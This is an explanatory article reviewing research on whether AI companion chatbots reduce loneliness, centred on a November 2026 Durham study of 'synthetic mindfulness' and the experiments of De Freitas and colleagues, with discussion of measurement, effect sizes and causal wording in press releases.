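# Do AI companions reduce loneliness? The November 2026 study on belonging and self-esteem, and the evidence around it

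## What loneliness is, how it is measured, and what an AI companion is

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to offer ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika or the personas on Character.AI. Some people turn to these programs because they are lonely, and psychologists and marketing researchers have spent several years studying whether the programs help. Their results conflict. In some experiments people feel less lonely after talking to a companion, while in some surveys people who use AI as a friend are lonelier than those who do not. On 2 November 2026 Durham University Business School announced a study whose researchers credit companions with strengthening users' belonging and self-esteem through what they call "synthetic mindfulness" (a user's perception that the companion is attentive, non-judgmental and responsive to their needs). The conflict is partly over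 facts and partly a result of researchers measuring "loneliness" in several ways and over very different periods.

### Loneliness as a gap

Perlman and Peplau (1984), in *Loneliness Research*, describe loneliness as the unpleasant experience of having social relationships that fall well short, in number or quality, of what one needs or wants. Most other scholars accept the outline of this definition. It implies that a person can become lonely by losing friends after moving to a new town, or by keeping the same friends but wanting more from them. An AI companion could likewise lower loneliness by supplying some of what a person misses, or by leading the person to want less from other people. Few would call the second outcome help, but either would improve a questionnaire score.

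Loneliness is therefore different from solitude, which is time alone and which many people enjoy, and from social isolation, which is a shortage of contacts that an outsider could count. People can be lonely in a crowd. Perlman and Peplau note that old people who have been isolated all their lives report less loneliness than old people who once had more ties, presumably because they expect less. An AI companion doesn't add a person to anyone's life, so it cannot directly reduce isolation, but it might still reduce loneliness.

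*Is loneliness the same as being alone?*, a study of high school students, found support for the gap model only with close friendships. The difference between students' ideal and actual number of close friends was associated with loneliness. If that holds more widely, a chatbot would have to feel something like a close friend to make much difference. The sociologist Robert Weiss distinguished emotional loneliness, the lack of an intimate attachment, from social loneliness, the lack of a community. A private conversation with a chatbot seems better suited to easing emotional loneliness.

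Loneliness also varies in how long it lasts. The psychologist Jeffrey Young, whose scheme Perlman and Peplau adopt, distinguished between brief lonely moods, situational loneliness after a divorce, death or move, and chronic loneliness, which he defined as two years or more without satisfactory relationships. Newer work often simply separates state loneliness, which a person feels now or because of passing circumstances, from chronic loneliness, which persists for months or years. Chronic loneliness worries clinicians most because it can lead to depression. It may also be harder to relieve by talking, since one early comparison found that chronically lonely people were worse at communicating their feelings than temporarily lonely people.

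### How researchers measure it

Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers measure it by asking people about it. The direct way is to use a single question, such as the one about the past week in the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging: "How often do you feel lonely?" *Single-item versus scale* reports that the answers range from 0 (rarely) to 3 (all the time).

Many people dislike calling themselves lonely, and the standard questionnaire, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, avoids the word. On the copy that UCLA makes available, respondents mark how often they have felt the way each statement describes, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). The statements include "I lack companionship", "There is no one I can turn to" and "No one really knows me well". Researchers reverse the scores for statements that describe feeling connected, such as "I feel in tune with the people around me", before adding up all the scores.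 The full version has 20 items, so totals range from 20 to 80.

Large surveys rarely have room for 20 items, so many use a three-item version. Respondents say how often they feel they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. They answer "hardly ever" (1 point), "some of the time" (2) or "often" (3), so total scores run from 3 to 9. Scores on the short and long versions are closely related. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* reports a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

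The period that a question covers can matter as much as its wording. *Only the Lonely* describes surveys of Norwegian students that included one question about "the past two weeks, including today" and others about the last year. Experiments on chatbots often cover a much shorter period. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people rate their loneliness before and after a conversation with a companion.

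Suppose someone who feels lonely most evenings rates her loneliness at 70 out of 100, talks to an AI companion for fifteen minutes, and then rates it at 50. A month later she fills in the three-item scale and answers "often" to all three questions, just as she did before she installed the app. Both results are accurate, because the ratings describe one evening, while her answers on the scale sum up thirty. She spent most of those evening hours away from the app, and the conversations didn't give her anyone to have dinner with. The opposite is also possible. A chat might not make her feel any less lonely that evening but still prompt her to call an old friend the next day.

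The scale was not designed with AI companions in mind. A devoted user may disagree with the statement "There is no one I can turn to" because she is thinking of her chatbot. Her loneliness score then falls, although her human relationships haven't changed. Whether that counts as less loneliness or as a misreading of the question depends on what one thinks a companion is.

### Belonging and self-esteem

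Psychologists use "belonging" to mean the feeling that other people accept and value you and that you have a real connection with them. Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued in *The Need to Belong* (1995) that people need frequent, mostly pleasant contact with at least a few others, within bonds of lasting mutual concern. An AI companion can provide frequent, pleasant contact, but it is less clear whether it can provide mutual concern, because software can produce caring sentences without caring about anyone.

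Self-esteem is a person's overall sense of their own worth. It is broader than confidence at a particular task, so a surgeon can be confident in their surgical skill and still have low self-esteem. In the best-known measure, which the sociologist Morris Rosenberg published in 1965, respondents rate how strongly they agree with ten statements, such as "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself".

Belonging and self-esteem are both closely related to loneliness. In work summarised by Perlman and Peplau, Leonard Horowitz and colleagues collected ordinary people's descriptions of a lonely person. In these descriptions, the typical lonely person thought "I don't fit in" and felt unloved and inadequate, which amounts to low belonging and low self-esteem. The UCLA loneliness scale also includes the item "I feel part of a group of friends", which could just as well measure belonging. Some link between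 belonging and loneliness is therefore built into the measures, which complicates any claim that a companion reduces loneliness by increasing belonging (what statisticians call mediation).

### What an AI companion is made of

All the main companion apps now run on large language models, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (May 2025). A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a passage, one fragment at a time. Developers add a consistent character and memory of past conversations, which the model doesn't have by itself.

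The character comes from a persona prompt, a block of text that the app places before the user's message and usually keeps hidden. It sets out the companion's name, temperament, way of speaking and relationship to the user. The app gives the companion a memory by storing past chats, or notes on them, and inserting the relevant pieces into the same prompt. Suppose a user types that the interview went badly. The model receives the persona description, a stored note that the user was nervous about an interview on Tuesday, the last few exchanges and the new message. It then continues the text in the persona's voice, so the companion seems to the user like a friend who remembered the interview.

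Users can choose a ready-made personality for their companion or write a backstory, and some apps charge about $10 to $20 a month for more control over appearance, traits and voice. Replika lets users choose a relationship type and charges for some of them, such as partner or spouse. Companions can also start conversations.

A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT uses the same kind of model but is built for a different purpose. De Freitas and colleagues reserve the term "AI companion" for applications that offer emotional interactions like friendship and romance, and they exclude ChatGPT and Siri. *Relationships in the Age of AI*, a review of the field, adds that a person's association with the system, which simulates a human bond, is ongoing.

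In practice, people ignore the boundary between companion apps and general assistants. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used the companion app Character.AI. Some had made an assistant more like a companion: 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. A finding about "AI companions" may therefore concern a purpose-built app or a general assistant that someone confides in, and the two may have different effects.

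### How many people use AI for company

Scientific American reported that companion apps such as Xiaoice and Replika had passed half a billion downloads by 2025 and that, by the companies' own figures, tens of millions of people used them every month. Download counts are weak evidence of how attached people are to these apps.

The Elon researchers estimate that 27% of American adult internet users use AI socially or emotionally. Newsday reported that the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 4,000 adults in May 2026 and drew from them a sample of 1,000 such users. This broad category includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, among them amusing themselves, romantic chat and company when lonely. In this group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, which is about 8% of adult internet users, and 38% agreed that they sometimes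 chat with AI just to feel less alone.

In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users of companion apps, only 12% said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and only 15% logged on every day. Personal conversation is also a small share of how people use general assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

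Younger people report more use. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) gives a similar share, more than a third, from a survey in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life. Around 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. In most countries, the most common rating for the relationship with the AI was medium, although almost half of the Australians with AI friends called it high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

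Gallup also found that respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers warned that they could not tell whether lonely young people turn to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the pattern. Young people who scroll through online content when lonely rated it about as helpful as others rated time with a friend in person, but those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. What people find helpful when they are lonely may therefore differ from what is associated with feeling lonely less often.

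### Separating cause from coincidence

A survey of this kind cannot show what causes what, so researchers run experiments. Suppose the question is whether an evening walk improves sleep. People who already walk may be healthier or less busy than those who don't, so comparing the two groups proves little. Researchers can instead use randomisation, such as a coin toss, to decide who walks. This makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The walkers might still sleep better because they spent half an hour away from their screens. To account for that, researchers can use an active control, in which the other group also does something, such as reading a printed book for half an hour.

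An effect size compares a difference with the ordinary spread between people. If the walkers then sleep six minutes longer on average, and sleep has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 60 minutes, the effect size is 0.1. The symbol for an effect size is *d* when it compares two groups, and often β when it comes from a regression. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

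Research on companions uses the same tools. Rose Guingrich, a psychologist at Princeton, has compared people who use a companion for three weeks with a control group who use word-puzzle apps, so that simply having a new app can't explain the result. De Freitas and colleagues compared chatting with a companion to doing nothing, watching videos and talking with a person. The choice of comparison matters because a companion that helps more than 15 minutes of doing nothing may still help no more than another pleasant activity.

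Zhao and colleagues instead tested the effect of taking AI away. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. On a 20-to-80 scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be one point. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group ended up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of this size can matter across millions of users, but it is far too small for any one user to notice with confidence.

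Dropout can also bias a randomised comparison, because people who leave may differ from those who stay. In this experiment, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that corrected for the uneven dropout, and it gave similar estimates.

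## The November 2026 study from Durham, Cardiff and Manchester

Varqa Shamsi Bahar, an associate professor of marketing at Durham University Business School, carried out the study with colleagues from Cardiff University and the University of Manchester. Durham University's *Staff profile* of Bahar lists the co-authors as Golossenko, Kim and Jaakkola. Their paper, *AI Companions and Loneliness* (2026), appeared online in the journal *Psychology & Marketing*. This account relies on the university's press release, *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, not the paper itself. ResponseSource, a press release wire service, distributed the release for BlueSky Education, a public relations agency.

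### Why some companions help and others don't

Bahar and his colleagues wanted to know why some AI companions seem to make their users less lonely while others do not. This assumes that at least some of them help. The Durham team asked about differences among users' experiences of companions, whereas De Freitas and colleagues compared companions with other activities.

The researchers ran one qualitative and four quantitative studies with 1,447 participants, 868 in the UK and 579 in the US. They looked at what people used companions for, how well the AI performed and how the conversations felt. Researchers who introduce a new concept often start with a qualitative study, looking for themes in interviews or open-ended answers. They use what people tell them to write questionnaire items, then test the items on larger samples in quantitative studies. The paper's subtitle includes "Conceptualizing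 and Operationalizing Synthetic Mindfulness", which suggests that Bahar's team did something similar, since to operationalise a concept is to find a way of measuring it.

The total was spread across five studies. If the four quantitative studies had nearly all the participants and split them evenly, each had about 350. A randomised comparison of two groups of 175 has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect (*d* = 0.3) at the usual 5% significance level. It has only about a 15% chance of detecting a very small effect of 0.1, the size that Zhao and colleagues found.

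### Synthetic mindfulness and the ordinary kind

The researchers say that relief from loneliness depends on the user seeing the companion as attentive, non-judgmental and responsive to their needs. They call this perception synthetic mindfulness.

A friend or chatbot can have some of these qualities without the others. A friend may listen closely to your account of a failed exam and then tell you that you should have studied, which is attentive but judgmental. A chatbot that answers every message with "your feelings are valid" is non-judgmental but doesn't seem attentive. Another chatbot might remember the exam and pass no judgement, but it isn't responding to the user's needs if it produces a revision timetable when they wanted sympathy.

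Synthetic mindfulness is a perception, so two people can use the same app with the same settings and only one may experience it. The program doesn't have to attend to anything in the way a person does. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект може зменшувати самотність, але є важливий нюанс* (2026), a Ukrainian news item about the study, wrongly describes synthetic mindfulness as an algorithm's ability to create the impression that it hears and accepts someone. An engineer could check for that ability by examining the software, but checking for synthetic mindfulness as the researchers define it requires asking the user.

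Mindfulness in the ordinary sense is something a person does with their own mind. Kabat-Zinn (2017), in *Too Early to Tell*, defines it as the awareness that comes from "paying attention, on purpose, in the present moment, and non-judgmentally". Academics across disciplines disagree about the details, but according to *Mindfulness Components and Their Clinical Efficacy*, most accept that it is a heightened awareness of present experience. The word "non-judgmental" also has a different meaning when users apply it to a companion. For Kabat-Zinn, mindful people notice how much they judge and try not to get caught up in it. Users who find a companion non-judgmental feel that it isn't judging them, but they may still judge themselves as harshly as before.

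Ordinary mindfulness may also reduce loneliness, though in a different way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Can teaching mindfulness through smartphones cure America's loneliness problem?* describes a trial in which 153 adults, randomly assigned to three groups, did a 20-minute guided exercise on their phones every day for two weeks. One group practised noticing physical sensations, such as breathing or the feel of clothes on the skin. A second group did this too, but also practised welcoming each sensation, even back pain, with a gentle "yes". The third, a control group, spent the time on free reflection and problem-solving. Only the second group became meaningfully less lonely. Their loneliness fell by 22%, and they had two more social interactions a day. The researchers followed participants for only a few days afterwards, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

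*Mindfulness training reduces loneliness and increases social contact* (2019) proposed that these skills may change how people see and relate to others. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies*, a review, covers four trials of in-person mindfulness groups that similarly aimed to change how lonely people relate to the thoughts that go with their loneliness. In one of the four, with 40 older adults, loneliness fell among those who took the course and rose slightly among those on the waiting list.

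Someone who learns to meditate can use the skill at work or at dinner with friends. The user of a companion doesn't have to learn anything, which is part of the appeal, but the quality that helps her is one she sees in the program, mainly while she is using it. Using the word "mindfulness" for both obscures this difference. Kabat-Zinn worried in 2017 that the term was at risk of losing its meaning, because some people were using it to sell products that had little or nothing to do with the practice. "Synthetic" gives some warning that Bahar's team mean something else, but a reader could still think that the companion teaches mindfulness or that the software is aware. The idea is closer to what other researchers call feeling heard.

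### Two pathways from the companion to less loneliness

According to ResponseSource, the researchers found that synthetically mindful companions reduced loneliness in two ways. The companions gave users a sense of belonging, helping them feel accepted, valued and connected. They also raised users' self-esteem by making them feel that they deserve attention and emotional effort.

As an invented example, Marta has moved from Porto to Leeds for a hospital job. Her colleagues are polite but have their own friends, and she eats alone most evenings. One night she tells her companion that she misheard a doctor, had to ask him twice to repeat himself and felt stupid. The companion's reply mentions that she was already nervous about this ward last week. It doesn't advise her to improve her English, and it ends by asking what happened next. Marta finds the companion attentive, non-judgmental and responsive.

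She may now feel that somebody is following her life in Leeds and is glad to hear from her, which is the belonging pathway. She had also begun to suspect that her colleagues never ask about her because she is dull. Half an hour of questions about her day seems to count against that, and she goes to bed thinking slightly better of herself, which is the self-esteem pathway. Both changes are relevant to loneliness as ordinary people describe it, since the typical lonely person in Horowitz's research thinks "I don't fit in" and feels inadequate. If the companion had instead given her five tips for learning medical vocabulary, Marta would have had little reason to feel accepted or interesting, and on the researchers' account she would probably have stayed about as lonely as before.

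The two pathways needn't occur together. Another user might enjoy the company every evening and still think he is worthless. Marta's reasoning about her own worth is also shaky. A busy colleague who spends half an hour on her troubles gives up something else to do so, which is evidence of how he values her. A companion would ask the same questions of anyone who opened the app. She may still feel better, because people don't always discount attention that requires no sacrifice. The wording of the release is ambiguous about whether such feelings cause the drop in loneliness or merely accompany it.

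### "Reduce", "may reduce" and "associated with"

The wording of the claim varies within the ResponseSource release. AI companions "reduce" loneliness in the headline and "may reduce" it in the first sentence. Further down, synthetically mindful companions "reduced" it through the two pathways, and a few lines later belonging and self-esteem "were associated with" lower levels of loneliness.

The last phrase is much weaker than the first, since things can occur together for any reason. People with a warm family might be more likely to feel that they belong, to like a chatbot and not to be lonely, even if the chatbot had no effect.

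Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues devised a seven-step scale for claims of this kind in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). "Associated with" is on the third step, "might increase" on the fifth and "increases" on the seventh. The Durham release contains claims ranging from the third step to the seventh. Sumner and colleagues scored each release on the strongest claim in its title and first two sentences, so this one would get the top score. They applied the scale to correlational research, in which researchers observe people without assigning them to groups. A third of the releases that leading UK universities issued about such research in 2011 made stronger causal claims than the papers they described. Of the news stories about the exaggerated releases, 81% exaggerated too, compared with 18% of stories about the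 others.

Strong verbs are sometimes appropriate. In *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with 312 press releases, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) suggested direct wording for experiments and cautious wording for correlational findings. They counted both "may" and "associated with" as cautious. They found no sign that hedging a headline reduced news coverage, and about 55% of releases were covered whether or not the researchers had suggested changes to their claims.

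Careful wording doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) gave people sentences about made-up things, such as "Denoden" being associated with a lower risk of "Flembers", and asked which caused the change in the other. When the question was about a lower risk, people picked the first thing as the cause in 94% of answers. In a later version, people could also answer that a third factor explained the link, and most still chose the first thing. The Durham sentence about "lower levels of loneliness" has much the same form, so many readers will probably interpret it as causal.

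Whether "reduce" is the right verb depends on how the researchers did the studies, and the release has no information on whether they used random assignment. They might have randomly given some people a companion with a warm, attentive persona and others the same companion with a curt one. If the first group ended up less lonely, the companion's manner made the difference and "reduce" would be fair, at least for that comparison. Or they might have asked existing users to rate their companion, their sense of belonging and their loneliness in one questionnaire. That could show only that the answers are correlated, since people who already feel better might well rate their companion more highly.

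The release also omits which scales the researchers used. The choice matters because questions about belonging and loneliness can overlap. The release includes no effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether users would notice the difference, and it doesn't mention how long the benefit lasted. Press releases seldom have room for such details, and the paper may well contain all of them.

### The limits the researchers set

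Bahar's claims in the ResponseSource release are narrower than the headline. He says companions may be particularly helpful for state loneliness, which is brought on by passing circumstances. His examples are moving to a new place and feeling that the people around you don't understand you while your home country is in political turmoil. This would include Marta but not a man who has felt lonely for ten years in the town where he grew up, and the release has no finding about people like him. It isn't clear whether the team compared state loneliness with other kinds or whether "particularly helpful" is Bahar's judgement.

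He also presents companions as the latest in a long series of substitutes for human company. People have long turned to books, television programmes, nature and music to feel connected when others were unavailable or when they didn't want company. He thinks companions add focused attention, replies that fit the user, and a safe place to talk about being away from family, trouble at work or a difficult relationship. The comparison is fair but limited, because a novel doesn't reply to its readers and few of them come to believe that it cares about them.

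The researchers warn that users who become deeply attached to a companion may lose track of what is real. Some may also come to prefer AI to human relationships, which could leave them more socially isolated. These warnings are compatible with the study's main finding, because someone who stops seeing friends and talks to a companion every night could be more isolated but feel less lonely.

The researchers recommend that developers build features that strengthen users' belonging and self-esteem, and that they add protections against the harms of attachment. The release gives no examples of either, and the two could conflict, since a user who feels accepted and valued by a companion has a good reason to become attached to it. Bahar says companions should complement human relationships and that their role should be temporary. For Marta, that would mean relying on the companion during her first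 winter in Leeds and opening it less often once she has people to eat with. Neither pathway gives her a reason to cut back. If the companion still makes her feel accepted in the spring, she has the same reason to open it as she had in January, and it's unclear whether a company that charges her monthly would want to change that.

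## The case that AI companions relieve loneliness

The main experimental evidence that some companions help, as Bahar's team assumed, comes from Julian De Freitas, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, and three colleagues. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the idea dates from 2022, when De Freitas was working on a case study of Replika and its investors told him the app made users less lonely. He built a friendly chatbot, talked to it for 15 minutes a day and was struck by how much better he felt.

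Supporters point out that many lonely people have nobody to talk to when they most want to, while a companion is available at any hour and its users don't feel judged. They also argue that feeling heard makes people less lonely even when they know a machine is producing the replies. In To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*, De Freitas writes that people who turn to the best companion apps to relieve loneliness mostly get what they want. He leaves open whether the apps will be good for society but thinks people should "keep an open mind on any tool that helps at all".

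### Company at any hour

Suppose Marta, the hospital worker in Leeds, gets home from a late shift at eleven. Her friends in Porto are asleep and she doesn't know anyone in Leeds well enough to phone, but her AI companion will answer within seconds. De Freitas and colleagues point out that basic conversations on most companion apps are free, while programmes that send people to visit or call the lonely are hard to expand because they need staff. The difference matters most for people who live in remote places or have trouble getting about.

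Marta might hesitate to phone a colleague even at a reasonable hour, because if she already suspects that she doesn't fit in, an unanswered call will seem to confirm it. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a 2026 paper in which De Freitas argues that companions offer instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection, a combination that human relationships rarely provide. Muldoon and Parke (2025) criticise the industry in *Cruel companionship*, but they acknowledge that users who review the apps favourably often praise them as non-judgemental, emotionally stable and always available.

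Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe an argument that people avoid empathising with others or grow tired of it, whereas software can keep producing sympathetic replies however often someone complains.

The argument from availability requires only that an AI companion be better than whatever the person would otherwise be doing at that hour, not that it be as good as a friend. For Marta at eleven at night, the alternative is watching videos or lying awake. The argument is much weaker for someone who could see a friend but opens the app instead.

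Some lonely people use chatbots for company. De Freitas and colleagues examined 3,201 conversations from two days on Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008. In about 5% of them, the user expressed loneliness, with messages such as "I've never had a friend before I met you." These conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest. In app-store reviews the researchers collected, loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave the app 4.7 stars on average, compared with 4.0 from other reviewers. This is weak evidence of relief, because people who felt worse and deleted the app may never have written a review, and De Freitas and colleagues note that lonely people may rate such apps more highly.

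### What it means to feel heard

De Freitas and colleagues think companions work mainly by making people feel heard. Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (*Feeling heard*, 2023) define this as the feeling that others receive what one communicates "with attention, empathy, respect, and in a spirit of mutual understanding". They drew the definition from research on couples, health care, workplaces and communication, and developed an eight-item questionnaire using surveys of 194 Dutch and 1,000 American adults.

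In their account, feeling heard has five components. The speaker needs voice, meaning the chance to speak if she wants to and say what she wants. She also needs to perceive attention, empathy and respect in the listener, which includes not being judged. The fifth is common ground, a sense that "we understand each other". When Marta tells her companion about the doctor she misheard, she has voice because she can tell the story in her own way and at any length. The reply mentions the detail about the ward, which gives her a sense of attention. Common ground is harder to attribute to a program, since it concerns what two parties share. But feeling heard is a perception, like synthetic mindfulness, so a chatbot can produce it in anyone who has the impression of being understood.

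Synthetic mindfulness and feeling heard both include attention and the absence of judgement. The remaining part of synthetic mindfulness, being "responsive to their needs", is close to what researchers on couples call perceived responsiveness, the belief that someone close understands, values and supports one's needs and goals. Roos and colleagues distinguish perceived responsiveness, a general view of another person, from feeling heard, which comes from a particular conversation. A lonely person could therefore feel heard after 15 minutes with a stranger, which makes feeling heard convenient to measure in short experiments with chatbots.

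Some evidence suggests that being heard by a near stranger reduces loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which loneliness fell after trained callers phoned people two to five times a week and listened with empathy for about ten minutes each time. In another study they cite, people who felt heard after disclosing a rejection were less lonely. However, the callers in the phone programme were human, and the people they phoned knew that.

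### When people know that the listener is a machine

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. The AI's replies made them feel more heard than the human ones did, but the same reply made them feel less heard when it was labelled as coming from an AI. According to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were true, and people felt equally heard by either source. The comparison with true labels is the relevant one for companion users, who generally know they are talking to an AI.

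Wenger and colleagues labeled every reply truthfully. In their first three experiments, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and then chose a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". They picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard. In one experiment, the AI's replies scored 0.84 points higher on feeling heard, on a seven-point scale, than replies written by undergraduates. The gap shrank to 0.21 when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other writers whose work raters had judged highly empathetic.

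In a fourth experiment, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives for which they would welcome sympathy. A stranger or ChatGPT, whichever the participant had chosen, replied to up to two of them. The AI's replies again made people feel slightly more heard, by 0.26 points. Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, although Wenger and colleagues suspect that some answered as if the AI were a person.

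These results support the claim that people can feel heard by something they know to be a machine. They are less informative about loneliness, which Wenger and colleagues didn't measure as an outcome. They measured feeling heard by asking whether a reply left people feeling comforted, cared for and validated, and people can feel all of that without feeling connected to the responder. When they asked directly about connection and authenticity, the AI had no reliable advantage over good human replies. The humans were also strangers who wrote a single message, whereas a friend would know more about the person and could visit the next day. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) describe the wider literature as conflicting, because people in some studies found social behaviour from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate.

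### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness directly. In April 2023 they recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with Jessie, a chatbot they had built on a version of GPT-3 and instructed to be creative, interesting and very talkative. Others chatted with another participant, or with Jessie presented as a human. A fourth group watched YouTube, and a fifth did nothing, with no devices, people or pets. Before and after, everyone answered the three UCLA loneliness questions about how they felt at that moment, on a 100-point scale.

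| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 (a rise) |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points in the group that knew it was talking to a chatbot, a small effect by the usual rule of thumb. The drop was about 20% of the group's starting score. De Freitas describes it in To Vima as a drop of 20 percentage points, which would be about three times as large.

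The researchers conclude that the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. The averages are close, but the groups were small. Judging by the test statistics in the working paper, the margin of error on the difference between the two falls in loneliness is more than six points either way, so the experiment could have missed a difference nearly as large as the effect. The person was also a stranger from the same website who was paid to chat by text, so even a precise tie would show only that Jessie was as good as that stranger.

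Loneliness fell by 3.7 points more among chatbot users than among YouTube viewers, but chance could easily produce a gap that size in groups of 54 and 37. The drop was statistically significant only for the chatbot, but that doesn't establish that the chatbot was better than YouTube. Its advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, at nearly 12 points, though five of those points come from the group that did nothing getting lonelier while they sat without their phones.

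The researchers told one group that Jessie was human to test whether knowing the truth spoils the effect. Only 37% of that group believed this, and the researchers analysed just those people, whose loneliness fell by 9.9 points. The believers started out lonelier and may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the extra three points are hard to interpret. People who knew that Jessie was a chatbot also became less lonely.

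The biggest weakness is that De Freitas and colleagues excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check. About three quarters of those excluded got a question wrong about whether they had predicted their feelings before or after reporting them, which the researchers attributed to confusion over answering the loneliness questions twice. The check came after the 15-minute activity, which could have affected who passed, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups were alike. When the researchers included everyone they had excluded, all the results remained significant and in the same direction. The exclusions therefore probably didn't create the effect, though they left the groups small.

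People who are asked how lonely they are before and after talking to a friendly chatbot also get a strong hint about the expected answer. In a later experiment, with 713 people, De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness only after the chat. Those who had talked to the companion averaged 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for a group whose chatbot could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and help with grammar (*d* = 0.40). In a separate comparison of three chatbots, a quarter of an hour with such a limited program left loneliness almost unchanged, which suggests that it did not exaggerate the companion's benefit by making people feel worse. The 713-person experiment is the most convincing of the short experiments because it had large groups and gave participants no early hint that loneliness was the subject.

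The after-only figures come from the 2024 working paper. When the *Journal of Consumer Research* published the work by De Freitas and colleagues in 2026, the 15-minute experiment became Study 2 and the week-long one Study 3. De Freitas and colleagues also reported that neither self-disclosure nor distraction alone explains the companion's effect. By October 2025, they were presenting the comparisons behind this claim. The chatbot had reduced loneliness more than journaling, which also involves disclosing feelings, and more than YouTube, which also distracts people. The YouTube result provides some of the evidence that the small 2023 groups could not.

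### A week of daily chats

A drop in loneliness that lasts a few minutes doesn't help much if someone is lonely every evening, so in April 2024 De Freitas and colleagues had people chat with Jessie for 15 minutes a day for seven days. Jessie now ran on GPT-4, kept notes of up to 200 words about each user and checked in if the user went quiet for two minutes. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The week of chats was completed by 314 people, and the week of surveys by 362.

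Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it (*d* = 0.20). It fell significantly every day, most on the first day and by about the same amount on each of the other six. Boredom evidently didn't eliminate the benefit within a week. De Freitas and colleagues had thought it might, because people in an earlier study had enjoyed a cruder chatbot less over time. Participants who sent more messages improved slightly more, but this doesn't show that longer chats help, because people also tend to write more when they are enjoying a conversation.

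Loneliness scores in the control group, which had no chatbot, fell by about 1.4 points a day, slightly faster than in the chat group. The researchers suggest that a daily survey about one's feelings may itself seem caring. Whatever the reason, the chats with Jessie can be credited at most with the drop in loneliness within each session, not with the decline over the week.

Even that drop may not be due to the chatbot, because the chat sessions took about 20 minutes and the control survey took only 1.4. Without an active control, nobody can tell whether a daily puzzle or podcast would have done as much. After their chats, people scored about 5.5 points lower on loneliness than the control group on average, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days. More people also dropped out of the chat group (23%, compared with 14% of the control group), and those who disliked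 Jessie had the most reason to leave. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts and when they matched the two groups on demographics.

The relief didn't build up from day to day. Seven drops of 5.9 points would add up to 41, more than the average person's starting score, so most of each day's relief must have worn off before the next chat. The chat group averaged 36.6 before its sessions, while the control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. There is no sign in these averages that people who talked to Jessie every day began the next session less lonely than people who never talked to her.

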